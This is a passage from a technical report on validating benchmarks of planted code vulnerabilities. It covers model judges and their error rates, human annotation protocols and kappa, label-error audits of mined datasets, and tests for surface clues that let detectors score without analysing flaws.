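Mou and colleagues also built a judge, VC-Judge, by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on programs labelled vulnerable or safe. They compared it with human experts on three sets of model-written programs: completions of 54 original tasks, completions of more complex versions of those tasks, and attempted repairs of vulnerable code. The table gives the share of programs on which each judge agreed with the experts.

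| Judge | Original tasks | Complex tasks | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-Judge | 78% | 74% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 71% | 70% |
| CodeQL | 63% | 71% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B without the extra training | 57% | 68% | 58% |

VC-Judge did best on every set, although its lead over GPT-4 Turbo is small. The percentages are consistent with sets of 216, 240 and 240 programs, so the lead would be four programs on each of the first two sets and 15 on the third. VC-Judge's training data also included 216 human-labelled programs from the code-completion test. If these are the same 216 programs, the first column partly measures what VC-Judge had already learned.

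An agreement of 78% can be enough to estimate how often a model writes insecure code but too low for labelling a benchmark. On the original tasks, VC-Judge's estimate of the share of secure programs was within 1.4 percentage points of the experts'. If the set has 216 programs, it called about 25 vulnerable programs safe and 22 safe programs vulnerable. These errors almost cancelled out in the estimate, but each of the 47 would be a wrong label in a benchmark.

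Mou and colleagues also tested VC-Judge on other programming languages and on classes absent from its training. It recognised between 89% and 100% of the vulnerable programs in each language. The reported results cover only successful detections, so they don't show how often VC-Judge would accept a safe program as vulnerable.

All of these judges are old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes, but they still make some. In the audit of CWE labels by Nong and colleagues, people did not confirm almost a quarter of the errors that the model judge reported, and GraftyVul's review agent approved samples with copied flags.

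### How judge errors affect the benchmark

The share of accepted items that are valid depends on the judge's error rates and on the quality of the candidates. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid, *a* the share of valid candidates that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of invalid ones that it accepts. The valid share of the accepted items is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates are valid, and a judge accepts 90% of the valid ones and 15% of the invalid ones. It accepts 270 valid and 105 invalid candidates, so 72% of the benchmark is valid. The table shows what happens if the builder adds a second judge with the same error rates or runs the first one again.

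| Method | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Valid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one vote | 270 | 105 | 72% |
| Two judges with independent errors, both must accept | 243 | 16 | 94% |
| Two judges with identical errors, both must accept | 270 | 105 | 72% |
| One judge, majority of three votes, purely random errors | 292 | 43 | 87% |
| One judge, majority of three votes, the same errors every time | 270 | 105 | 72% |

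Repeated votes remove only errors that vary between runs. If the judge always labels a certain kind of harmless edit as a flaw, all three votes will be wrong. Two different judges can also make the same mistakes, because their developers trained them on largely the same public code and security advice.

Real checks usually fall between independence and complete overlap. In the data from Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL and Semgrep both raised a false alarm on about 6% of the safe programs, compared with 3.4% if their errors had been independent. They also both reported 30% of the genuine flaws, compared with 18% under independence. The two effects almost cancelled out. When both tools raised an alarm, they were right 76% of the time, compared with 77% for independent tools. A builder therefore needs to measure how often two judges accept the same invalid candidate and how often they accept the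 same valid one, not just how often they agree overall.

The share of a benchmark that is valid depends as much on the quality of the candidates as on the judge. In the smart-contract study, 32 of 193 distinct candidates were valid. The judge in the example would accept about 29 of these and 24 of the 161 invalid ones, so 54% of the benchmark would be valid. If 80% of the candidates were valid, the same judge would produce a benchmark that was 96% valid. Builders therefore can't assume that a judge will be as precise with a new injector as it was in another study.

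Small tests of a judge leave a lot of uncertainty. If a builder tests a judge on 20 candidates known to be invalid and the judge accepts three, the estimate of *b* is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. With *p* at 30% and *a* at 90%, the valid share of the benchmark could then be anywhere from 50% to 92%.

### When these checks are good enough

Judges and analysers work well for sorting candidates. In the example with 300 valid candidates in 1,000, one judge reduces the number that need an exploit or a human review from 1,000 to 375 and keeps 270 of the valid ones. This lowers the number of reviews per valid item from 3.3 to 1.4. Korda and Evron use their judge this way, then test the findings that remain plausible by generating and running an exploit.

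The 625 rejected candidates include 30 valid ones, so the builder should inspect a random sample of the rejections to see what kinds of valid flaw the judge rejects. If these are mostly subtle flaws, the benchmark will be too easy, particularly for the judge and similar models.

Static analysers and model judges may provide the best automatic evidence available for flaws without an executable oracle. For example, after a pattern rule finds a weak hash function, a model judge can consider whether the hash protects anything that matters. A judge can also look for missing authorisation, but it has to guess who may see what unless the builder states this.

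These checks can also help decide which candidates people should review. Cases where two judges disagree are worth reviewing because at least one judge must be wrong. Reviewers also need a random sample of the candidates that both judges accepted, since reviewing only the disagreements would miss every error the judges share.

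## Checking with human annotators

GraftyVul's copied flags passed both the exploit test and the model judge, so people still have to read at least some of the candidates. Reading code is slow and people also make mistakes, so a benchmark builder needs to plan what to ask annotators, what to show them and how to measure their errors.

### What people have to decide

Deciding whether a flaw belongs to the class on its label often takes judgement. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used an AI agent to reproduce published flaws, including one in the compression library Zstandard. The public record describes that flaw as a race condition (CWE-362), where the outcome depends on the timing of operations that run at the same time. The reproduction revealed a write past the end of a buffer, which happened because the code did not check the buffer's size. An annotator has to decide whether the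 race condition or the missing check was the root cause.

Annotators also have to settle what the attacker can do. *VADER*, a benchmark of 174 real vulnerabilities (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a Python function that asks for a book code and calls itself again after every invalid entry. Enough invalid entries crash the program, which fits CWE-674, uncontrolled recursion. If the program runs on the user's own computer, the user crashes only their own session. If many people share one running copy, any of them can crash it for the rest. The code is the same in both cases, so an annotator needs to know who uses the program.

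People also need to judge whether a developer could plausibly have written the flaw, because a third of GraftyVul's deliberately contrived attempts passed its automated checks.

Finally, someone has to confirm that the exploit depends on the flaw named in the label. Reviewers in Zhang and Chen's study rejected one case in which the program crashed in a calling function, before the labelled function had received the input.

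### How accurately people judge vulnerable code

Developers often miss well-known flaws unless somebody tells them to look. *Less is More* (2022) reports an experiment in which developers reviewed code containing a vulnerability. One vulnerability was the use of MD5 in a password function, and 79% of the participants without security instructions missed it. The reasons they gave most often were lack of knowledge, attention to other aspects of the code, and wrong assumptions about what the code did.

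Participants told to focus on security were "eight times more likely" to find a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, so the detection rate rose less than eightfold. If 21% of people find a flaw unprompted, multiplying the odds by eight raises the share to 68%. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises another experiment with a similar result. Several developers missed an easy vulnerability, but many others found it once they knew the change contained one.

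These participants were reviewing code as developers, and security specialists presumably do better. How often specialists disagree gives some idea of their accuracy. Two research teams, led by Croft and by Risse, separately audited the same 70 functions from BigVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions mined from security fixes. Zhang and Chen compared the results and found that the teams agreed on 54 functions (77.1%). If both teams had been answering the same question, at least one would have been wrong about each of the other 16, and the teams' average error rate would have been at least 11%.

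But Croft's team asked whether a function was relevant to the reported vulnerability, while Risse's team asked whether the function itself was vulnerable. Some of the 16 disagreements may therefore reflect different criteria.

Experts can also apply the same categories with different strictness. For *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers rated 210 explanations of code that a DeepSeek model had written. One reviewer rated 44 of them (21%) worse than partially correct, while the other rated 15 (7%) that low. A builder who hired only the stricter reviewer would have reported an error rate about three times as high as one who hired only the other.

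### An annotation protocol

Annotators need to know the programming language and the class of flaw. Liu and colleagues required their reviewers to have at least six years of security experience, but a short test on candidate flaws with known answers checks this knowledge more directly. The versions of the invoice shop would make a reasonable test for SQL injection. An annotator who accepts the version with the integer conversion as a genuine injection isn't ready to label that class.

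Each annotator answers every acceptance criterion separately, using a written rubric based on those criteria. The rubric has to state whether a real flaw other than the intended one counts. Zhang and Chen's agent and Risse's team reached different verdicts on 21 BigVul functions. For 17 of these, the agent judged that it had demonstrated a defect in a function that the team had called secure. The team had attributed the published flaw to another function in seven of the 17 cases, and had decided that the code change wasn't a security fix in the other ten. Much of this disagreement comes from the definition of a vulnerable function, because the agent accepted any demonstrable defect.

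The rubric should also allow the answer "cannot tell". When two people reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions, they found that the evidence supported 545, contradicted 12 and was insufficient for 24. The reviewers would have had to guess about those 24 if the form had offered only "yes" and "no".

The builder then reveals the material in stages:

1. The annotator sees the edit, the surrounding program and a statement of who the attacker is, but no label, exploit or explanation from the injecting model. The annotator records whether the edit creates a vulnerability, which class it belongs to, and how data travels from source to sink.
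2. The builder reveals the label and the acceptance criteria. The annotator answers each criterion and cites the lines of code that support the answer.
3. The builder reveals the exploit and the log of its run. The annotator decides whether the attack uses the labelled flaw and needs only the access that the attacker would have.

Annotators may change their answers at any stage, but the form keeps the earlier ones.

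Annotators see the label second because it influences what they look for. An annotator who has already read "SQL injection in `find_invoices`" will look for a query with a variable pasted into it. The version with the constant year also has that pattern, so the annotator may confirm the label without checking where the year comes from. A successful exploit would influence the annotator even more, and a copied flag makes an exploit succeed.

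Annotators should still see the label eventually, however, because the experiments with developers suggest that people overlook real flaws when nobody points them out. Missing the flaw in the first stage is therefore not a reason to reject a candidate. These misses help show how hard the item is, and changes of mind after the label appears show how much the annotators rely on it.

Annotators can agree with more of the labels and still produce a worse benchmark. Suppose 80% of the candidates are valid, and an annotator who can't see the labels accepts 85% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones. If seeing the labels raises these rates to 95% and 30%, the annotator agrees with 82% of the labels instead of 70%, but the share of invalid items in the benchmark rises from 3% to 7%.

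At least two people should judge each candidate without seeing each other's answers. The smart-contract study used only one evaluator. When the judges disagree, an adjudicator reads their reasons and either decides or asks for more evidence, such as another exploit. The builder should save the judges' answers before any discussion, since agreement reached afterwards isn't independent.

Unmarked control items in the queue measure each annotator's accuracy during the work. Some controls are genuine vulnerabilities with a carefully checked exploit, and others should be invalid candidates that cover the known kinds of failure, including harmless edits, flaws of a different class than intended, copied flags and contrived code. If every candidate in the queue were genuine, annotators would soon learn to accept them all.

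### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who accept most candidates will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is the product of the two annotators' acceptance rates plus the product of their rejection rates.

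Suppose Ana and Ben judge 100 unfiltered candidates, and then another 100 that have already passed an exploit test.

| | Unfiltered candidates | Filtered candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 40 | 93 |
| Only Ana accepts | 10 | 3 |
| Only Ben accepts | 10 | 3 |
| Both reject | 40 | 1 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 92.3% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

For the unfiltered candidates, each annotator accepts half, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.60. For the filtered candidates, each accepts 96%, so chance agreement is 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.923. Ana and Ben's agreement exceeds chance by 1.7 of a possible 7.7 percentage points, so kappa is about 0.22.

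Kappa is lower for the filtered candidates even though Ana and Ben agree more often. This doesn't mean that the labels are bad, because the sample contains too few invalid candidates to show whether Ana and Ben can recognise them. Of the seven candidates that Ana or Ben rejected, both rejected only one.

In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, two reviewers rated 205 and 209 of 210 explanations by GPT-5.4 as fully correct. These totals mean they agreed on at least 97% of the explanations, yet kappa can't have been higher than about 0.33. The paper reports moderate kappa values and attributes them to the large majority of "correct" ratings. Benchmark builders should therefore publish kappa with the four counts behind it (both accept, both reject, and each way of disagreeing), and include enough known-bad controls to test whether reviewers agree on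 rejections.

Annotators can agree closely and still be wrong. If Ana and Ben see only the text of `find_invoices`, which is the same in the genuine injection and in three of the failed candidates, they could both label all four genuine and be wrong about three. Shared training, a vague rubric or a visible label can produce this mistaken agreement, and control items can expose it.

### How three benchmarks used reviewers

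Reviewers checked every item in BenchVul, VADER and the Deception Benchmark from Amazon Web Services (AWS), but the reviewers' independence varied. AWS released its benchmark in September 2026 and described it in *The state of AI for security*.

| Benchmark | Origin of the items | Who checked every item | What that checker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchVul | Mined flaws, plus model-written ones for rare classes | The paper's first author, after filtering by models | The intended class |
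| VADER | Flaws that experts found in open-source code | One of five security engineers | The submitter's full report |
| Deception Benchmark | Code written for the benchmark | Several reviewers, not identified as people or models | Neither the other reviews nor the original reasoning |

#### BenchVul

For BenchVul, Li and colleagues had models discard code changes unrelated to security. When a vulnerability class had too few real examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote vulnerable and repaired pairs and GPT-4o checked them. The first author then reviewed every pair until each of the 25 classes had 50 pairs.

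All these pairs had therefore passed a complete human review. In a later check of 275 pairs, seven researchers still rejected 22 (8%). The 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 12%, or roughly 70 to 150 of the 1,250 pairs. Some of the 22 may be mistakes by the second reviewers, but the result suggests that one careful reader isn't enough to validate the pairs.

#### VADER

Liu and colleagues describe VADER's process as double annotation. The first expert submitted a flaw with its CWE class, an explanation, a severity rating, a patch and a test. The second checked that the flaw was real, that the class was correct, and that the test detected the flaw before the patch but not after it. This review was thorough, but the two judgements weren't independent, because the second expert started from the first one's conclusions. Two or more experts later scored the models' answers without knowing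 which model had written them, which makes the scores more reliable but not the labels.

Twelve of the 174 cases (7%) have the lowest severity rating, which VADER defines as a "latent weakness not currently exploitable". These cases don't meet the condition that an attacker can trigger the flaw, though they may still be worth reporting to a developer.

#### The AWS Deception Benchmark

AWS's benchmark tests whether models can distinguish vulnerable code from safe code that looks dangerous. In 6,988 of its 9,695 scored samples, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a subtle fix. In the other 2,707, whether the code is vulnerable depends on the surrounding system, such as a network rule that blocks an attack the code would otherwise allow.

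Several "independent reviewers" examined each label without seeing one another's reviews or the reasoning that had produced the label. If they disagreed, an adjudication step compared the original reasoning with the sample, and unresolved cases went to people. AWS repeated the process until reviewers contested fewer than 3% of the scored samples, and aimed for under 1% to remain in dispute after human adjudication. It moved contested samples to an unscored pool and never changed their labels.

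AWS doesn't say in its announcement whether the blind reviewers were people or models. It mentions people only for the unresolved cases and a final check of 100 samples, and refers readers to an accompanying whitepaper for the full process. Help Net Security's report on the release, *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*, also distinguishes the "independent reviewers" from the "human reviewers" who handled unresolved cases. Models probably did most of the blind reviewing, since reviewing nearly 10,000 samples several times would be a very large job for specialists.

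If so, the reviewers must have worked under different conditions from the models that AWS tested. When given the code and asked a direct question, the 12 tested models called between 41% and 99% of the safe samples vulnerable. Reviewers who behaved the same way would have disputed a large share of the safe labels. Different prompts or more context could explain the difference, but the announcement doesn't describe the reviewers' instructions.

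AWS's method of choosing difficult samples makes the label review especially important. AWS generated samples, tested them on leading models and made them harder, dropping any that a model easily answered correctly. But a sample with a wrong label also looks difficult, because a model that analyses it correctly will appear to be wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, that a model gives the true answer 90% of the time, and that the builder keeps only the samples where the model disagrees with the label. That leaves 95 samples with correct labels and 45 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 32%.

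Moving contested samples out of the scored set is a good defence against wrong labels. AWS claims that, because of this rule, a bad challenge "can never introduce a wrong label into the scored set", which is true only in the sense that the review creates no new labels. A wrong original label will stay in the set if every reviewer makes the same mistake. The rule also tends to remove subtle flaws, because competent reviewers are more likely to disagree about them.

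### What a clean sample of 100 shows

AWS reports that people found no label errors in 100 randomly drawn scored samples. This is good evidence that errors are uncommon, but it doesn't rule them out. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of drawing *n* samples without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A draw of 100 samples would contain no errors 37% of the time if the error rate were 1%, and 13% of the time if it were 2%.

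The upper limit at 95% confidence is the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%.

The scored set could therefore contain up to about 286 wrong labels, too few to explain the models' poor results. Even if all 286 were in the safe half, they would make up about 6% of it, while the lowest false-alarm rate under direct questioning was 41%.

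If annotators find no errors in a sample of *n* items, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Establishing a much lower limit takes a much larger sample, and a single error raises the required sample size by more than half.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Sample size with no errors | Sample size with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Error rate below 3% | 99 | 157 |
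| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Error rate below 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

The builder has to fix the sample size in advance. Somebody who keeps checking until the result looks good enough can't use these figures.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70% of errors and find none in a sample of 100, the true error rate could still be as high as 4.2%. AWS's announcement doesn't report how many people reviewed each of the 100 samples or whether they saw the labels first. Mixing bad controls into the audit would give an estimate of how many errors the reviewers miss, but the audit would need enough of them. An annotator who rejects all 20 bad controls might still accept up to 14% of such items.

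A single random sample provides little information about smaller groups within the benchmark. AWS's benchmark covers more than 70 CWE classes, so a random sample of 100 cases would contain only one or two from a typical class. It would also contain about 28 cases that depend on the surrounding system, and even if none of those had an error, the upper limit on that group's error rate would be 10%. To make a claim about a particular group, a builder has to draw a separate sample from it.

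### Label errors in mined datasets

Audits of mined datasets provide a standard for comparison. The auditors take a random sample of functions labelled vulnerable and check each against the code, the fix and the public record. The table gives the share of labels that four teams judged correct. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the figures for Croft's team, and those for Risse's team come from Zhang and Chen. The others come from *DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) and *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PrimeVul.

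| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% | – |
| Devign | 80% | 47% | – | 24% |
| DiverseVul | – | 65% | 60% | – |
| CVEfixes | – | – | 52% | – |
| CrossVul | – | – | 48% | – |
| D2A | 29% | – | – | – |
| SVEN | – | – | – | 94% |
| PrimeVul | – | – | – | 86% or 92%, by labelling rule |

The Zstandard flaw illustrates the main cause, which is labelling every function that a fix changed. BigVul labels all four changed functions vulnerable, although the fix only added debugging messages to three of them. Some errors can be found without expert review. After removing comments and differences in spacing, Zhang and Chen found that 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul also appear with a non-vulnerable label.

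Estimates of Devign's label accuracy run from 24% to 80%, a far wider range than samples of 50 to 100 functions would produce by chance. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the function was relevant to the report behind the label, and didn't check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Ding and colleagues required that the code change fixed a security vulnerability and that the function itself was vulnerable. A benchmark's accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the builder also publishes the rubric.

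Ding and colleagues used two researchers with several years of security experience and one senior expert as annotators. The annotators decided by majority vote, and the expert led a discussion whenever any of them was unsure. Ding and colleagues' results for Devign also show that human labelling doesn't guarantee quality, because many of the code changes that people had labelled as security-related don't fix vulnerabilities.

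PrimeVul improves on the older datasets by labelling fewer of the changed functions as vulnerable. One rule labels a function only if the fix changed no other function, and 86% of those labels were correct. The other uses the experts' analysis in the CVE entry to identify the function, and 92% of its labels were correct. With 50 functions per rule, the 95% confidence intervals are about 74% to 93% and 81% to 97%, so the audit doesn't establish which rule is better. SVEN's labels were similarly accurate, at 94%, but its developers labelled it by hand and it has only 803 vulnerable functions in nine CWE classes, compared with PrimeVul's 6,968 in 140.

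Zhang and Chen's agent later tested every function labelled vulnerable in three of these datasets. It confirmed a defect in 92% of PrimeVul's functions, 56% of DiverseVul's and 40% of BigVul's. It rejected the label for 1.5% of PrimeVul's functions and 43% of BigVul's, and left most of the rest undecided. Its test was less strict than Ding and colleagues' criterion, because the defect did not have to be the published one or reachable by an attacker. In the blinded review, people agreed with 91% of the agent's confirmations for PrimeVul.

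BenchVul's 8% error rate is about the same as that of PrimeVul's better rule. GraftyVul's automated checks alone would have left an error rate of at least 30%, which is lower than BigVul's or DiverseVul's but higher than PrimeVul's. Builders who plant flaws should be able to achieve lower error rates than the best mined datasets, because they know exactly which lines changed and can run the program with and without the change.

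## Testing whether surface clues give the flaw away

Knowing which lines changed helps a builder confirm a planted flaw. But if the tested system can also identify those lines, it can find the flaw without analysing it. Suppose the injecting model leaves the comment `# year is not escaped here` above the SQL injection in the invoice shop. The flaw is real, the label is correct and the exploit works, but a detector that reacts to the comment gets the same score as one that traces the year from the request to the query.

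Annotators might accept this item too if the builder asks them only whether the flaw is genuine.

### What the clues look like

| Clue | Example in the invoice shop |
|---|---|
| Leftover marker or comment | `# TODO: escape this` above the query |
| Telling name | A function called `find_invoices_unsafe` |
| Unusual style | The edited function has type annotations and a long description, and no other function does |
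| Code beside the program's logic | A new page at `/invoices/debug` that the rest of the shop never uses |
| Repeated edit pattern | Every vulnerable item has a variable pasted into a query, and no safe item does |
| Difference from a public original | The shop is a popular demonstration program, and the tested model remembers the original query |

Older benchmarks contain crude versions of these clues. Korda and Evron point out that Juliet's file names include the class of the flaw, as in `CWE89_SQL_Injection`. Many of its function names also contain "good" or "bad". *VulnLLM-R* (2025), which trained a model to detect vulnerabilities, therefore cleaned Juliet before using it. It removed all comments from the C and C++ code, replaced the revealing function names with random ones, and deleted CWE numbers and words like "good" from variable names and printed messages.

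LAVA's magic numbers are a subtler clue. A fuzzer can collect the constants in a program and try them as inputs, and Bundt and colleagues found that this works well on LAVA's flaws. The planted flaws also tended to lie along the path that the program takes on most inputs. In more than 80 years of processor time, the eight fuzzers found none of the 50 published natural flaws in the same collection of programs.

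A repeated edit pattern can be part of the flaw. For example, it is sensible to flag a variable pasted into a query, so the builder shouldn't try to hide that pattern. The pattern becomes a shortcut only if no safe item contains it, so the builder should add safe items that do, such as the version of the shop that converts the year to an integer. The builder should also limit how often the same edit appears, since four in five outputs in the smart-contract study were duplicates.

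### Classifiers that see only word counts

Few published experiments test for surface clues in flaws planted by language models, and most measurements of such clues come from mined flaws. Pushkar and colleagues name sudden changes in style as a possible clue in their benchmark.

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained a simple classifier on three mined datasets. Its only input was the number of times each word occurred in a function, which doesn't show whether a check came before or after a copy, or which variable the check concerned. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The last column below is derived from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

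| Dataset and measure | Word counts | Best detector in the comparison | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 86% | 96% | 9% |
| Devign, accuracy | 63% | 68% | 52% |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 11% | 48% | 10% |

On BigVul, a classifier that uses only word counts comes within about ten points of the best detector. On Devign, it achieves most of the best detector's improvement in accuracy over always giving the same answer. Accuracy is a better measure than F1 there, because calling every function vulnerable gives an F1 of 65%, higher than the classifier's 62%. On DiverseVul, the classifier is almost useless, which suggests that the dataset has fewer clues of this kind, though it may have others.

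Risse and colleagues say they did not prove that the leading detectors use the same clues. Their result shows that a system could score well on BigVul or Devign without understanding the code. Duplicates may explain part of the BigVul score, because a classifier can recognise a function that also appeared in its training data.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on PrimeVul. A classifier received 23 counts for each function, such as the number of loops, local variables and `goto` statements. It achieved an F1 of 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for UniXcoder, the best language model tested. A classifier given only one of the counts reached more than 90% of the language models' performance. Complicated functions may really contain more vulnerabilities, so the link between the counts and vulnerabilities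 is not necessarily an accident of the dataset, but a detector that relies on the counts hasn't analysed any particular flaw.

The same experiment shows that a restricted classifier can reveal surface clues without proving that every tested system can use them. The classifier and UniXcoder both learned from PrimeVul's labels. GPT-4o was only prompted, and it scored 5.3%, barely above the 4.4% for random guessing. A model that hasn't trained on the labels can't have learned that functions with many local variables are more often vulnerable in this dataset, but it can still predict that a function called `bad` is vulnerable. Statistical clues therefore matter most when the tested systems train on part of the benchmark, while comments and names can help any system.

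The builder of a planted benchmark can train a word-count classifier on some hosts and test it on others, keeping every version of a host on the same side of the split. A second classifier can use only style features, such as line length, comment density and the share of functions with type annotations. With equal numbers of vulnerable and safe programs, accuracy should be close to 50% if surface clues don't give the flaw away. On 400 test programs, a result above 55% is unlikely to be due to chance. The builder should then identify the words or features the classifier relies on, remove or balance them, and train a new classifier to see whether other clues remain.

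### Asking again without the decisive code

The builder can also delete the lines that contain the flaw, delete the corresponding lines from the safe version, and run the detector again. A detector that still identifies the vulnerable programs must be using something other than the flaw.

With paired items, much of this test can be done without a model. The two versions of a program should be identical except for the lines that make one of them vulnerable. Any other difference, such as a new import or a reworded comment, is a possible clue. The builder can restore the original text wherever the flaw doesn't depend on the change, then rerun the exploit to check that it still works.

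Mined datasets provide an accidental version of this experiment, because they usually contain single functions without the surrounding program. Risse and colleagues examined 151 functions that they had confirmed as vulnerable and judged that none could be recognised as vulnerable without more context. They also took 90 functions labelled safe and, for 82 of them, invented a context that would make the function vulnerable. Their standard is strict, since even a function that crashes when an argument is zero counts as dependent on context, because its callers might never pass zero. Even so, high scores on such data are hard to explain by analysis of the flaws alone.

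*Sifting the Noise* (2026) describes a more extreme test. Three models were given only the name of a test case, such as `BenchmarkTest00171`, without its code, and asked whether the case was vulnerable. The cases came from the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of Java test programs. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%, so none of them seems to have memorised the answers by name. They might still recognise a program when they see its code.

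### Paired items

Clues can also come from the choice of safe programs. If the vulnerable programs are all web shops and the safe ones are all calculators, a detector only has to recognise a shop. Pairing each vulnerable program with a safe version of itself removes this difference. AWS does this for most of its benchmark.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, measured how much the choice of safe functions matters. They merged three mined datasets and built two sets from the same vulnerable functions. The safe half is unrelated functions in one set and patched versions of the vulnerable functions in the other. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the set with unrelated functions and tested it on both.

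| Safe functions in the test | Flaws found | Safe functions wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated functions | 84.4% | 22.8% | 83.7% |
| Patched versions | 97.5% | 94.4% | 72.7% |

The model had learned to recognise the kind of function that tends to have a flaw, but not to tell whether the flaw was still there. Its F1 on the patched versions was 72.7%. Judging by the published scores, about 57% of that test set was vulnerable, so labelling every function vulnerable would have given an F1 of 72.8%.

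Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect. The share of flaws found differs between the rows, so the two tests can't have used exactly the same vulnerable functions. If Huang and colleagues divided the two sets separately, some functions in the second test may have been in the model's training data, and their patched copies would have resembled code it was trained on. Mined labels are also unreliable. If the "vulnerable" half of a pair was never vulnerable, no detector can tell the halves apart for the right reason. Planted pairs that have passed a differential exploit test largely avoid that problem.

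A builder should count a pair as correct only if the detector flags the vulnerable version and clears the safe one. Random guessing scores 25%, and giving the same answer every time scores 0%. Qwen3-8B cleared only 5.6% of the patched versions, so it can't have judged many pairs correctly. A poor pair score suggests a weak detector, not a flawed benchmark. The builder should worry if detectors do much better when the safe programs are unrelated to the vulnerable ones than they do on pairs, because scores published on unrelated programs would overstate the detectors' ability.

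### Harmless edits by the same model

Pairing vulnerable and safe versions of the same program removes clues that come from the host program, but it can make clues in the edit more useful to a detector. If the safe version is the untouched original, the language model has edited only the vulnerable one. A detector could then judge every pair correctly by recognising the model's editing style.

Suppose the injecting model adds a comment to 80% of the functions it edits, while 20% of the original functions have one. A detector that calls every commented function vulnerable will find 80% of the flaws and wrongly flag 20% of the safe functions. If the same model also makes a harmless edit to each safe function, 80% of those will have a comment too. The detector will then flag 80% of both groups, so comments will no longer help it tell them apart.

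This is why both versions should pass through the injecting model. In the invoice shop, the original query lists the owner first and the year second. A harmless edit could swap them:

```python
def find_invoices(user, year):
    sql = "SELECT id, total FROM invoices WHERE year = ? AND owner = ?"
    return db.execute(sql, (year, user)).fetchall()
```

The edit changes the same lines as the planted flaw but leaves the protection in place. The builder should run the exploit and the regression tests on this version too, because the model may break something by accident. The prompts for the two versions should also match as closely as possible, because a model asked for a "secure" edit may add extra validation or reassuring comments that reveal which version is safe.

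Harmless edits should also involve the same kinds of changes as the vulnerable ones. If most planted flaws are missing checks, as in the smart-contract study, a system that sees both versions can simply call the shorter one vulnerable. Some harmless edits should therefore delete a redundant check or a logging statement, and some planted flaws should add code.

The controls can separate detectors that would otherwise look the same. In this invented example, the numbers are the share of programs that each detector flags:

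| Version of the program | Detector that analyses flaws | Detector that recognises edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 10% |
| Harmless edit | 12% | 65% |
| Vulnerable edit | 70% | 70% |

The two detectors would get identical scores if they were tested only on originals and vulnerable edits. A much higher alarm rate on harmless edits than on originals is a concern. In that case, the builder should use the harmless edits as the safe half of the benchmark and report the alarm rate for the originals separately.

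It is unclear how recognisable a model's edits are. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience tried to tell a language model's bugs from real ones. They were right in 55.2% of 377 answers, barely better than guessing. They identified 64.8% of the real bugs but only 45.1% of the synthetic ones, partly because they answered "real" more often. These were ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities, and a classifier may detect patterns that people miss.

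The closest published experiment to these controls concerns hardware. In *AttackonCTF*, Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied HackTheSilicon, a competition whose organisers plant flaws in public chip designs. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to look for 50 planted flaws in the public design OpenTitan. One detector received only the differences between the original and modified designs. Another received the modified code, along with related code retrieved from the public project and entries from the CWE catalogue.

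A language model then rewrote parts of the design without changing what it does, by renaming signals, reorganising logic and adding harmless differences. The researchers compiled each result and used a formal tool to prove it equivalent to the version before rewriting, so the planted flaws remained.

| Detector | Flaws found, before and after | Reports that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
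| Sees only the differences | 83.3%, then 54.3% | 67.2%, then 15.5% |
| Sees the modified code and retrieved material | 77.1%, then 48.9% | 69.2%, then 15.3% |

The first detector raised about one false alarm for every two correct reports before the rewriting and more than five for every correct report afterwards. Even the lightest rewriting roughly halved the share of correct reports. Rostami and colleagues conclude that the detectors mainly compared the design with its original and did not analyse its security.

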